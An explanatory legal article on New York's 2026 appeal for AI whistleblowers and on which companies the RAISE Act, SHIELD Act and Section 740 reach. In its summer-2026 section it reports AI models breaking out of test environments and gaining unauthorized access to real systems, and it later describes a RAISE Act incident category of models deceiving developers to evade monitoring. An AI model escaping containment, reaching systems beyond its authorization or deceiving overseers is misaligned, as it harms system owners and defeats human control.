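# What the New York Attorney General's September 2026 call for AI whistleblowers means for AI companies' compliance

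## The September 2026 alert and who it addresses

In September 2026 Letitia James, the Attorney General of New York State, publicly asked people who work at AI companies to report unsafe or illegal practices to her office. Her office is the state's chief civil law enforcer and can investigate companies and take them to court. A whistleblower is someone with inside knowledge of an organization who reports its misconduct to a manager, a public authority or the press. AI companies usually require their staff to keep secrets, often for good commercial reasons, so the call matters for their contracts with workers, the ways workers can raise concerns and the treatment of anyone who complains.

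James's appeal ("the alert") was public by the afternoon of Thursday, September 17. That day, *New York wants AI whistleblowers to reach out* (Clark, 2026), an item in an Albany politics newsletter, reported that the state was "now actively soliciting" complaints from employees of AI companies that may be skirting state law. *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (FingerLakes1.com, 2026) gave a fuller account that evening. Both outlets paraphrase the alert, so a policy or training course that quotes it should use the wording in the office's own release.

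### What James asked for

James addressed employees "and others with information about possible violations", and her office applied the guidance to any worker with relevant inside knowledge. FingerLakes1.com reported no limit by seniority, job title or size of employer. On those terms, a contractor who labels training data could file a complaint as readily as a research director, and someone who left the company last year probably could too.

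The office wants information about how companies develop AI products, including anything that may violate state or federal law. James said that her staff were watching cybersecurity, economic and other safety risks from new AI systems, and that companies must obey the law and protect the public however promising the technology is. She asked for reports of both unsafe and illegal conduct, but a worker who reports a reckless decision that breaks no statute may be in a weaker legal position than one who reports a crime.

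Her office named two state laws, the RAISE Act and the SHIELD Act. The RAISE Act, New York's new statute on the most capable AI models, requires large developers to publish their safety measures and quickly report security and safety incidents. James's office helped draft it and can sue companies that do not comply. The SHIELD Act requires companies to use reasonable safeguards for private data. State officials said that the office also has wider civil authority over privacy violations, hacking and fraud, and that this can extend to alleged breaches of federal laws such as the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US statute against breaking into computers.

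The RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so missing safety disclosures that a worker reported to the Attorney General's office in September 2026 could not yet have violated it. The SHIELD Act and the federal hacking statute already applied, so a complaint about customer records left on an open server, for example, could have led to an immediate investigation.

The alert created no new legal duty, because an attorney general cannot make law by press release. James named no company and no investigation. A company that left its policies unchanged on September 18 broke no rule by doing so, and any liability it has comes from the statutes. The alert did make it more likely that a worker with something to report would know where to take it. FingerLakes1.com reminded readers of the invitation in November, when James set up a dedicated AI enforcement unit, in *New York creates AI enforcement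 unit to target scams and privacy threats* (2026).

### The portal, and whether it pays

James directed workers to a whistleblower portal that her office had opened almost seven years earlier. The law firm Lowenstein described the launch to its clients in *New York Attorney General's Office Launches First-in-Nation Whistleblower Portal* (2019). At the time, whistleblowers first downloaded Tor, free software that routes internet traffic through a chain of relays to hide its origin from the receiving site. They then submitted a complaint and received a unique code, which let them return to the complaint and exchange private messages with the office without giving their names. *NY AG Launches Online Whistleblower Portal*, by the law firm Cadwalader on Mondaq, quotes the office as aiming to "attract, engage and protect whistleblowers."

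Workers can file confidentially or anonymously. The office knows who filed a confidential complaint but keeps the name to itself, and it never learns who filed an anonymous one. The code lets investigators ask an anonymous worker for a document, a date or the name of a system and get an answer, which makes the complaint more useful to them than an unsigned letter. The office's first inquiry to a company may therefore already be detailed, with no indication of who supplied the details. Tor hides the sender's address, but managers can still guess who filed a complaint from its content, for example if it describes a meeting that only four people attended.

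When it opened the portal, the office said it welcomed all complaints but saw a particular need for them in industries it called "opaque". According to Lowenstein, the office cited its 2018 report on virtual markets, the platforms where people trade cryptocurrency, and its investigations of data breaches that companies had not disclosed. AI development is opaque too, since outsiders rarely see how a company trains or tests a model before release.

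James had made a similar appeal before. Whistleblowers Blog's *New York Attorney General Calls for Crypto Whistleblowers to Come Forward* reports that, after heavy losses in the cryptocurrency market, she encouraged "workers in crypto companies who may have witnessed misconduct" to file complaints. She also addressed deceived investors then. The AI alert is aimed at insiders, which makes sense because the industry's early warning signs are mostly visible only to people within the companies.

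The alert offers no reward, according to FingerLakes1.com's report. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator, can pay whistleblowers between 10 and 30 percent of the money it collects when their original information leads to a successful case with sanctions above $1 million, according to the law firm Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026). Whistleblowers Blog likewise directed crypto workers who hoped for an award to the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates commodities and derivatives markets. A worker whose employer has misled investors about its AI therefore has a financial reason to report to the SEC, and the alert contains nothing about choosing New York instead.

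### The events of summer 2026

In the summer before the alert, OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of testing environments and gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. The Business Journal (2026) reported that both companies paused some evaluations while they added monitoring and other safeguards.

On Tuesday, September 8, Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years as a researcher at the two companies, announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. He accused both companies of caring more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety, and wrote that they were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report, put the audience for his posts at 100 million people. Two current Anthropic employees replied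 in agreement. Anthropic had recently said that it was acting to put safety ahead of speed where the two conflict.

James published her alert nine days after Coxon's posts. FingerLakes1.com's account does not connect the alert to Coxon or to the escaped models, so any link is an inference, though a fairly easy one. Her office singled out hacking and named the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and the two companies had just disclosed unauthorized access to other people's computers. It is harder to say whether a company breaks that law when its model gains such access without anyone intending it.

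Coxon's case also shows that much of what worries AI workers falls outside an ordinary legal complaint. He publicly accused two companies of moving too fast in a race that could end in catastrophe. He cited no particular statute in those posts, and he took the matter to the public rather than to a regulator. An enforcement lawyer can do more with a narrower, less dramatic report of which system reached which records, on what date, and which manager decided to tell nobody.

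### Terms from employment law

Suppose an engineer finds that a model under test has copied customer records to an unsecured server. She tells her manager, who does nothing, so she writes to the Attorney General's office. Her report is a protected disclosure if the law forbids her employer to punish her for making it. Whether the law protects her is a separate question from whether she was right to be alarmed. *Whistleblowers and AI*, by Phillips & Cohen, a firm that represents whistleblowers, explains that protection depends on the kind of misconduct and on the statute or program involved.

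General state laws against retaliation may protect a worker if the conduct she reports violates another state law, such as a law against fraud, deceptive practices or theft, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*. The engineer with the exposed records has a fair chance of meeting that test. A colleague who thinks the company should have spent another three months on safety testing may not, unless the statute also covers dangers to the public. James's invitation does not extend a statute's protection to reports the statute does not cover, because an attorney general cannot change the law by inviting them. For most private employers in New York, the relevant statute is Section 740 of the state's Labor Law.

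Retaliation is harm that an employer does to a worker because of a protected disclosure, including dismissal, demotion and threats. Most disputes are about whether the disclosure caused the harm. A company may still discipline a whistleblower for something unrelated, but it should expect to have to prove that the reason was unrelated, and a dismissal two weeks after a complaint looks bad whatever the worker's personnel file contains. Bloomberg Government objects to relying on these rules because few workers can afford to lose their livelihood, so many will stay silent unless the law lets them recover what they lose.

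A confidentiality agreement is a contract in which a worker promises not to reveal certain information. The promise may appear in an employment contract, a code of conduct, or a severance agreement that a departing worker signs in return for pay. Companies have a legitimate interest in such agreements, since a rival would pay well for the design of an unreleased model. But federal rules restrict companies from using them to stop people from reporting possible violations to the SEC or the CFTC, as Phillips & Cohen note. Lawyers therefore usually add a carve-out, a clause stating that the duty of confidentiality does not prevent a report to the authorities. If there is no carve-out, a worker may reasonably believe that she would be sued for using James's portal.

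### What law firms tell companies

Much of what compliance staff read about a development like this comes from client alerts, which are short, free bulletins that law firms publish to tell current and potential clients about a legal change and what to do about it. Lowenstein's note on the portal is typical, with four paragraphs of news followed by the names of two lawyers to contact. Some alerts survey a whole field, as Gibson Dunn's *New York Attorney General Enforcement and Policy Update* (2026) does for businesses that operate in the state. Firms also reach readers through Mondaq, a website that republishes legal commentary.

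These bulletins are useful, but they are also marketing. Debevoise's guidance closes with a notice that some jurisdictions may consider it attorney advertising. Mondaq's *Recent Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Privacy Legislation in New York State* ends with a warning that it is only a general guide and that readers should seek specialist advice, which law firms sell. Firms that defend employers benefit when employers feel exposed, and firms that represent workers, such as Phillips & Cohen, benefit when workers feel they have a case. Both have an incentive to make the risk sound large, though that doesn't make their account of the law wrong. A careful reader will use a bulletin to find the statute and then read the statute.

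Debevoise made the case for preparing on March 30, 2026, almost six months before James spoke. The firm argued that AI whistleblowers were a growing risk even though the Trump administration had cut back enforcement in general and paid less in awards. It said the SEC and the Justice Department both still treat AI as a priority. Agentic AI, which completes tasks with little or no supervision, can exceed its authorization or reach data it should not. The public is also wary of AI. In a Pew survey, only 17 percent expected it to have a positive effect on the United States over the next two decades, and in a December 2025 YouGov survey, only 5 percent said they trusted it "a lot".

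Debevoise's evidence only weakly supports its conclusion. Those surveys measure the mood of the general public, not of engineers with access to internal logs, and Debevoise gives no count of AI-related complaints. By its own account, the SEC had brought only one AI-related fraud case under its current leadership, and its awards to whistleblowers of all kinds fell to $60 million in fiscal 2025. The resignation and the incidents of the following summer support the firm's prediction better than anything it could cite in March.

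Its argument about timing is stronger. Under a Justice Department program, a company that reports its own misconduct as soon as practicable, and within 120 days of an internal complaint, can earn a presumption that prosecutors will not charge it, if it meets the program's other conditions. An individual can earn a share of forfeited money, but only for information the government does not already have. Both therefore have a reason to report first, and Debevoise expects some workers to skip the internal complaint. James's portal offers no such reward, but it makes reporting outside the company less risky because workers can use it without giving their names.

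Most of the ten measures Debevoise lists fall under three tasks. The first is to review confidentiality agreements, including severance agreements, releases and codes of conduct, for anything that could impede a report to the SEC. The second is to handle internal complaints well, by answering promptly, taking even vague or inflammatory complaints seriously, explaining the company's decisions to the person who complained, and putting someone who understands AI on the investigation. The third is to prevent retaliation, by training managers, protecting the identity of anonymous complainants, and consulting a lawyer before cutting off a complainant's access to systems or buildings. Debevoise also suggests that using outside counsel may strengthen a claim of legal privilege over the investigation, which is sound advice, though the firm has a commercial interest in giving it.

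The guidance predates the alert and is mostly about federal agencies. It mentions New York only in citing Section 740 as a basis for lawsuits. Its advice on contracts follows an SEC rule and concerns reports to the SEC. A company that followed it exactly could have agreements that expressly allow workers to contact the SEC but leave unclear whether they may contact the Attorney General.

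## Which companies New York law can reach

A company has a nexus to New York when its workers, users, data, sales or operations connect it to the state closely enough for a New York law to apply. The connection required varies by law. For example, a start-up in Austin may have no obligations under the RAISE Act but still have to protect the passwords of its customers in Queens. A software firm with no customers in New York but one employee there may be barred from punishing that employee for making a complaint.

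A company should therefore check each law separately, starting with the RAISE Act because it has numerical thresholds and a registration deadline. It should then check the SHIELD Act, the Attorney General's general powers over fraud and illegality in business, and finally Section 740, whose coverage can differ from one worker to the next.

### The RAISE Act: size and computing power

Many articles about the RAISE Act describe a version that never took effect. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original bill on December 19, 2025, after agreeing with lawmakers to amend it. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley, lawmakers introduced the amendment on January 6, it passed its second chamber on March 11, and Hochul signed it on March 27. The amendment, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repealed the original statutory article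 and replaced it with a new one.

Cozen O'Connor's *New York's RAISE Act*, an example of the earlier commentary, describes duties for "large developers" and mentions that amendments were coming. Loring (2026), in *New York's RAISE Act*, explains that accounts from that winter disagree because the bill as first enacted identified developers by their spending on computing, while lawmakers had promised to replace that test with a revenue test of $500 million. The old spending threshold was $100 million, and the old text also covered some companies that distill models, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. A compliance memo that includes either the spending test or the distillation provision is outdated and should be discarded.

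The final text first defines a frontier model as a foundation model that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. A foundation model is one trained on broad data, designed for general output, and adaptable to many tasks. The operation count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer.

The later training can push a model that is near the threshold over it. Engineers commonly estimate the operations in a training run by multiplying six by the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and by the number of tokens (the fragments of text it trains on). For 500 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, that gives 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13), or 6 × 10^25, which is under the threshold. If the company then spends another 5 × 10^25 operations on reinforcement learning, the total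 is 1.1 × 10^26 and it has a frontier model. A company that logs only its original runs could cross the threshold without noticing.

A frontier developer is a person or organization that has trained or begun training a frontier model. The computing power it intends to use counts, as well as what it has already used, so a lab can fall under the Act months before it finishes a model.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) advises that companies that only use, license, host or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers. This excludes most businesses that call themselves AI companies. A start-up that fine-tunes someone else's frontier model is a harder case, because the rule for counting computing power mentions modifications to "a preceding foundation model". But the definition of a frontier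 developer depends on the computing power that the developer itself has used or intends to use, so a start-up that adds a little training to another company's model probably doesn't qualify. The state could settle the point by regulation.

A frontier developer is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Affiliates are companies under common control, and the revenue need not come from AI or from New York. A small research subsidiary of a large retailer would qualify if it trained a big enough model. On January 1, 2027, a company near the threshold may not know whether it qualifies, because the test will use 2026 revenue and few companies will have closed their 2026 books by then.

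News reports tend to merge the revenue and computing thresholds. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) describes the law as applying to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which omits the computing test. A bank with $10 billion in revenue that buys its chatbot from a vendor does not have to register. The description also omits smaller frontier developers, which do not have to register either. They must still report critical safety incidents, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) correctly notes.

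### The RAISE Act: location, exclusions and registration

The Act applies only to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State". Coverage depends on the model's connection to the state, so a company's headquarters and place of incorporation are irrelevant. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A lab that sells New Yorkers subscriptions to its model has clearly deployed it in the state.

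The Act usually applies to developers who make their models available in New York, which is how Davis Wright Tremaine describes its scope, but the text is broader. A lab that has released nothing could come under the Act if staff in Manhattan help train a model or use it internally. The Act doesn't define "developed" or "operating", and it sets no minimum for "in part", so nobody yet knows whether a single researcher writing training code in Brooklyn, or a rented server in Buffalo, would be enough.

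The Act has few exemptions. It exempts accredited colleges and universities in New York State to the extent that they do academic research on AI models. It also exempts the Empire AI consortium, a state-backed research computing project, and its associated institute. It does not exempt universities in other states, nonprofit labs, or developers of open-weight models, who publish the trained parameters for anyone to download.

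A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. According to EconoTimes, the registration portal opened on November 10, 2026, and companies must register by January 1, 2027. The portal belongs to the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator. DIGIT is the unnamed "office" in older summaries.

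Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* sets out what the statement must contain:

- the developer's identity and every name under which it does business
- the address of its principal place of business and of each New York office
- its owners, which for a privately held company means everyone with a beneficial interest of 5 percent or more, now or in the past five years (for a publicly traded one, only holders of 50 percent or more)
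- three contacts, in order of priority.

DIGIT can ask for more information. The developer must also pay a share of the cost of running the scheme and renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes owner or the information changes materially. A private lab that raises money often may have to refile whenever a new investor's stake passes 5 percent. The choice of contacts also matters, because they will receive inquiries from DIGIT and other government bodies, presumably including the Attorney General's office. DIGIT will publish the list of companies that have filed, without the contact details, so workers and investigators can see which companies are not on it.

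If a company misses the deadline, DIGIT can, after notice and a hearing, fine it $1,000 for each day it fails to file and can collect any share of the costs it owes. The state can also bring enforcement actions against companies that fail to register, though Chip Dispatch reports that a spokesperson declined to give specifics about those actions. The subsection that sets the daily fine mistakenly refers to anyone who develops or operates a "large frontier model", a term the Act never defines. A defendant might use that to contest the fine, though the general ban on operating without a statement uses the correct term.

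Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* advises companies that develop foundation models and do business in New York to first work out which category they fall into. A company that decides the law doesn't cover it should record the computing and revenue figures it relied on, and check them again before each large training run and at the end of each year.

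Federal law could still displace the Act. StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) describes President Trump's 2025 executive order as banning states from enforcing their own AI laws. But an executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and New York is going ahead. Congress could override the Act, but the proposal StateScoop discusses, the Great American AI Act, was still a discussion draft in mid-November. It would be unwise for a developer to skip registration in the hope that federal law will displace the Act.

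### The SHIELD Act: whose data the company holds

The SHIELD Act has no revenue threshold and does not require a company to be present in New York. Its security duty, set out in the New York State Senate's *Data security protections*, covers any person or business that owns or licenses computerized data including the private information of even one New York resident. Before 2019, the state's breach law covered only those who conducted business in New York, but the SHIELD Act removed that condition. Fisher Phillips' *New York Expands The Data Breach Umbrella* (2019) described the law as reaching businesses that possess New Yorkers' private information.

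The definition of private information decides most cases. It appears in the breach-notice section, New York State Senate's *Notification; person without valid authorization has acquired private information* (2025), and covers information that identifies a person, combined with a sensitive item such as a Social Security number, a driver's license number, financial account details, biometric data used to confirm identity, medical information or health insurance information. Encrypted data do not count unless someone has also obtained the key. The definition also covers a username or email address together with a password or security answer that would open an online account, but not a mailing list of names and email addresses.

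The medical item, which includes information about a person's medical history or mental or physical condition, deserves the most attention from AI companies. If a chatbot user in Albany describes her depression, and the company stores the conversation unencrypted under her name, the log may well be private information, even though nobody designed the product to collect health data. The same could be true of training data that contain leaked records about New Yorkers. The definition excludes information lawfully made public from government records, but it has no general exception for information found on the open web. It is unclear how courts would treat a large scraped dataset.

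Small businesses must still have reasonable safeguards, scaled to their size and to the sensitivity of the data. A business counts as small for this purpose if it has fewer than 50 employees, less than $3 million in revenue in each of the last three fiscal years, or less than $5 million in total assets. Because any one of these conditions is enough, a lab with 40 staff and $200 million in revenue counts as small.

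The breach rules also cover companies that only store data for others, since they must tell the data's owner about a breach. Nearly every employer holds its workers' Social Security numbers for payroll, so a company with no New York customers can come under the Act by hiring one New Yorker.

### The Attorney General's general powers

Two older statutes let the Attorney General act against businesses of any kind. The first is section 63(12) of the Executive Law. It applies when a person engages in "repeated fraudulent or illegal acts", as quoted in a decision published by the New York Courts, or shows persistent fraud or illegality in doing business. The "repeated" requirement is easy to meet because it includes conduct that affects more than one person. The illegality can be a violation of another statute, so the office can use the section to pursue alleged violations of federal law.

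The second is section 349 of the General Business Law, the state's main consumer protection statute, which long prohibited only deceptive practices. Arnold & Porter's *New York Enacts FAIR Business Practices Act, Expanding State Enforcement Power* (2026) explains that a law signed on the same day as the original RAISE Act lets the Attorney General challenge "unfair" and "abusive" practices too. In cases she brings, the conduct also no longer has to be "consumer-oriented", so the section could now cover a dispute between an AI vendor and its business customers. Hochul later signed an amendment to this law as well, so a company should read the current text.

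Under the version of section 349 on the New York State Senate's website, the Attorney General may sue anyone who conducts business or furnishes a service in the state, "whether or not the person is without the state". A Texas company that sells to New Yorkers over the internet fits that description. The section may not reach that company's dealings with customers in Ohio, because New York courts presume that the state's statutes do not govern conduct wholly outside the state. In *Goshen v. Mutual Life* (2002), the Court of Appeals, New York's highest court, held that a consumer suing under section 349 must have been deceived in New York. The Attorney General's office needs conduct in the state or aimed at people there, such as a false safety claim in advertising that New Yorkers see before they subscribe.

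Even where a statute applies, a New York court needs personal jurisdiction, which is power over the defendant. The US Constitution limits that power, and a state legislature cannot extend it beyond those limits. In *Daimler v. Bauman* (2014), the US Supreme Court held that a company can generally be sued on any subject only where it is "at home", normally the states where it is incorporated and headquartered. Elsewhere, under *Ford v. Montana* (2021), the claim must arise from or relate to the company's own contacts with the state. New York's long-arm statute lists the contacts that count, including doing business in the state and contracting to supply goods or services there.

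The Attorney General can fairly easily establish jurisdiction over most online businesses with paying customers in New York. In 1999 a New York court let the Attorney General proceed under section 63(12) against an online casino licensed in Antigua, whose parent company had an office on Long Island, because the casino had offered gambling to New Yorkers. But the jurisdiction requirement limits what a case can be about. A lab headquartered in California can expect to have to defend a suit in New York over what it sold or did there, but it has a good objection to a suit about something unconnected with the state. The Court of Appeals held in *Aybar v. Aybar* (2021) that registering in New York as an out-of-state corporation does not waive that objection.

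The same limits apply to subpoenas, which the Attorney General can issue before she sues anyone. If a company refuses to comply, her office must ask a court to enforce the subpoena, and the court needs jurisdiction over the company. Being based outside New York is a weak defense by itself. In 2020 a New York appeals court allowed James's investigation of Bitfinex and Tether, affiliated cryptocurrency companies based overseas, to continue despite their objection that they were beyond her reach. Hinshaw & Culbertson's *Governor Hochul Signs Chapter Amendment to the New York FAIR Business Practices* (2026) notes that before a suit under section 349, a company gets notice and ten calendar days to argue against it in writing. A company with a serious jurisdictional objection should prepare it before the notice arrives, because ten days is little time to find out where its customers live.

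### Section 740: where the worker works

Section 740, the state's law against retaliation, covers any private employer with at least one employee. Since 2022 it has protected former employees and individual independent contractors as well as current employees. The law does not specify whether the worker must be in New York. The Court of Appeals has not decided the question, so lawyers argue from cases about other employment laws.

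The leading case is *Hoffman v. Parade Publications* (2010). Hoffman worked in Atlanta for a company headquartered in New York City, and he alleged that managers in New York had dismissed him because of his age. The Court of Appeals held that the state and city human rights laws did not protect him, because a nonresident must show that the discrimination had an impact in New York, and it was not enough that the decision was made there. In *Syeed v. Bloomberg* (2024), the same court allowed nonresidents to bring claims when an employer turns them down for jobs based in New York, because they would have worked there.

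Federal judges have taken a similar view of the Labor Law, which includes Section 740. *O'Neill v. Mermaid Touring* (2013) concerned overtime for an assistant who traveled the world with a singer. The court held that the state's overtime rules did not cover work done outside New York.

By analogy, Section 740 very probably protects someone who regularly works in New York, whether from an office or from home, wherever the employer is. It probably does not protect someone who lives and works in Ohio for a Manhattan company. The analogy is imperfect because a law against discrimination and a law that encourages reports of public dangers have different purposes. A worker in Ohio dismissed for reporting a danger to New Yorkers could argue that the impact was in New York. For workers who divide their time between states, nobody can say with confidence how many days a month in New York are enough.

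Jurisdiction can also be a problem. If an out-of-state company merely tolerates an employee's choice to work from her New York apartment, it can argue that it has not done business in the state. That argument is weaker if the company recruited her there or has her serve customers there.

### Four companies compared

Four fictional companies show how the tests combine. The first is a San Francisco lab with $3 billion in revenue, a model above the computing threshold, subscribers everywhere and an office in Manhattan. The second is a Texas start-up with $20 million in revenue and 40,000 New York users, who log in with passwords to an app built on another company's model. The third is a Denver firm that sells software to mines and trains no large models. Its only tie to New York is an engineer who works from Brooklyn. The fourth is a foreign developer that belongs to a group with revenues above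 $500 million. It has trained a model above the threshold and posted the weights online for free, and it has no staff, offices or user accounts in the United States.

| Company | RAISE Act | SHIELD Act | General powers | Section 740 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco lab | Yes, and it must register | Yes | Yes, for conduct tied to New York | Yes for Manhattan staff; probably not for San Francisco staff |
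| Texas start-up | No | Yes | Yes, for dealings with New York users | No, unless someone works in New York |
| Denver firm | No | Yes, for the engineer's own records | Little to act on beyond her employment and data | Very probably yes for the engineer; jurisdiction disputable |
| Foreign developer | Yes on paper; enforcement unsettled | Unsettled; depends on its training data | Unsettled | No |

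It is unclear which of the San Francisco lab's employees Section 740 protects. If a manager in Manhattan dismisses a researcher in San Francisco for a complaint, *Hoffman* suggests that she has no claim under Section 740, though California's laws may protect her. Her case is much stronger if she spends every other week in the Manhattan office. Applying the New York standard to all staff would be simpler for the lab than tracking how many days each person works in New York.

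Revenue growth alone would never bring the Texas start-up under the RAISE Act, because the start-up has not trained a frontier model. The Act's duties apply to the developer whose model it rents. If the start-up let users sign in through another company's accounts instead of with passwords, it would hold less private information, but the SHIELD Act could still apply if it held card numbers or users' medical details.

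The Denver firm could easily overlook its New York ties. Its engineer's payroll file contains her Social Security number, and she can probably sue under Section 740 if the firm punishes her for a protected disclosure. If the firm did train frontier models, her work might also mean it had developed one "in part" in New York.

A foreign developer that publishes its model's weights is the hardest case. Publishing weights for anyone to copy closely matches the Act's definition of deployment, and once a company in New York downloads and runs the model, the model is operating in the state. The scope clause does not require the developer to run it. The registration rule is narrower. It applies when the developer itself develops, deploys or operates the model in New York, and a foreign developer could argue that it posted a file for the whole world rather than deploying the model in New York.

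The developer would also have a constitutional argument. In *J. McIntyre v. Nicastro* (2011), the Supreme Court held that New Jersey's courts had no jurisdiction over an English manufacturer that sold its machines through a US distributor, even though one of the machines had injured a worker in New Jersey. The case is an uncertain guide to a file that thousands of New Yorkers may have copied, because it concerned a heavy machine and no majority agreed on the reasons. Even if James won, she might struggle to collect, since courts in many countries refuse to enforce another government's penalties. The developer's position would be far weaker if it also sold New Yorkers access to a hosted version of the model, because it would then have customers, contracts and probably account data in the state.

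## What workers might report and the penalties that could follow

The Attorney General's office can win a penalty or a court order only if what a worker reports matches a legal claim. Most complaints from inside an AI company would fall under one of six:

| What the worker reports | Law | What the office must prove | What the company could owe |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large frontier developer ignores its own safety framework | RAISE Act, from 2027 | A difference between the framework and what the company did | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation |
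| A large frontier developer hides a critical safety incident | RAISE Act, from 2027 | An incident that meets the Act's definition, and no report within 72 hours | The same |
| New Yorkers' private records are unprotected | SHIELD Act | Safeguards that were not reasonable | Up to $5,000 per violation |
| Managers keep quiet about a data breach | SHIELD Act | A breach and no notice within 30 days; for a penalty, also knowledge or recklessness | Victims' losses, plus a penalty of up to $250,000 |
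| The company advertises safety tests it never ran | Section 349 | A materially misleading claim | Up to $5,000 per violation, plus restitution |
| The company lets its AI agent break into other people's systems | Section 63(12) with a hacking law | Repeated violations of the hacking law, including intent | Restitution and damages, but no fine under section 63(12) itself |

### RAISE Act: safety frameworks and false statements

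From January 1, 2027, a large frontier developer (one above the Act's computing and revenue thresholds) must publish and follow a frontier AI framework that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The final text, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

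The framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which the company considers a model dangerous, its use of outside testers, the security of unreleased model weights, and the risks of using its own models internally. The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.

The Act sets no minimum level of safety, so insiders can help most by showing that a company's practice differs from its framework. Suppose a framework promises that outside experts will test whether each new model could help someone make biological weapons before the company releases it. The framework and the release date are public. A worker who knows that the experts delivered their results a week after the release can supply the missing date, and the office then has most of a case and doesn't need to show that anyone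 was harmed.

Developers must also publish a transparency report whenever they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model. Large developers must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results. They may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. A worker could report that a summary left out a bad result, or that the company redacted something as a trade secret when it was only embarrassing.

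No frontier developer, large or small, may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not misstate their compliance with their frameworks. The text does not limit this ban to published documents, so it could cover a podcast interview or a letter to a customer. A statement is exempt if it was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. An executive who sincerely called a model safe, but had ignored three memos to the contrary, would have trouble showing that the statement was reasonable, and an insider could provide those memos.

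### RAISE Act: incidents and the 72-hour clock

Developers have to report only a "critical safety incident", which means one of the following:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or steals them, and death or bodily injury results
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a frontier model and this causes death or bodily injury
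- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behavior, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

Under this definition, a developer would not have to report the theft of a leading model's weights to the state unless someone was hurt. The escapes from testing environments that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in the summer of 2026 would be doubtful cases. Without an injury, they would count only if the model deceived the developer, and a model can leave a badly sealed test environment without deceiving anyone. Many incidents that alarm staff will therefore not be reportable. A company that decides an incident falls outside the definition should write down why, since a worker may describe the same incident differently to the Attorney General's office.

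A developer has 72 hours to report a qualifying incident to DIGIT, the state office that administers the Act. The period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or when it learns enough facts to reasonably believe that one has. The statute does not specify which controls when they differ. The safe reading is whichever comes first, because otherwise a company could delay its report indefinitely by never making a determination.

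The Act also leaves open whose knowledge counts as the developer's. Under ordinary agency law, a company is generally treated as knowing what its employees learn in the course of their jobs. If an engineer emails her manager the relevant logs at 9 a.m. on Monday, the Attorney General's office can argue that the report was due by 9 a.m. on Thursday, even if the safety committee did not meet until Friday. An internal complaint may therefore start the 72-hour reporting period, and the email would prove when that period began.

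California's SB 53 allows 15 days for the equivalent report, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, so a procedure built around that deadline will be too slow for New York. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Wiley reads the Act as still requiring the report to DIGIT within 72 hours.

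Incident reports are exempt from the state's freedom of information law, so companies have a weaker excuse for withholding them to protect secrets. But DIGIT must consider passing the reports to the Attorney General's office. Investigators could then compare a company's report with what a worker submitted through the whistleblower portal.

### RAISE Act: penalties and the January 2027 start

The final text lets the Attorney General sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, depending on severity, as news reports said. The penalty clause covers failing to publish or transmit a required document, making a banned false statement, failing to report an incident, and failing to follow the company's own framework. Wiley counts a missing disclosure statement as well. Under that reading, a company that never registers could face a penalty of up to $1 million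 on top of DIGIT's $1,000 a day.

The Act does not define what counts as one violation, or specify whether a violation is "subsequent" only after a court has ruled on an earlier one. If the office proved three false statements in one lawsuit, the maximum could be $3 million (three first violations) or $7 million (one first and two subsequent). For a company with just over $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million penalty is about 0.2 percent of that revenue, and a finding that the company lied about safety would probably hurt it more.

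The penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer that conceals an incident breaks the Act but faces no fine under this clause. But the Act preserves remedies under other laws, so the office could try using section 63(12) if the violations were repeated. Private individuals cannot sue under the Act.

New York courts presume that a new statute does not apply to past conduct unless the legislature clearly provides otherwise, and the RAISE Act has no such provision. The office therefore cannot seek RAISE penalties for an unpublished framework, an unreported incident or a false statement that was over and done with in 2026. Some conduct will straddle the date:

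- **Frameworks.** The duty applies from the first day and covers a developer's existing models, so a company needs a compliant framework on its website on January 1.
- **Transparency reports.** A model that a company deployed in 2026 needs no report until the company substantially modifies it.
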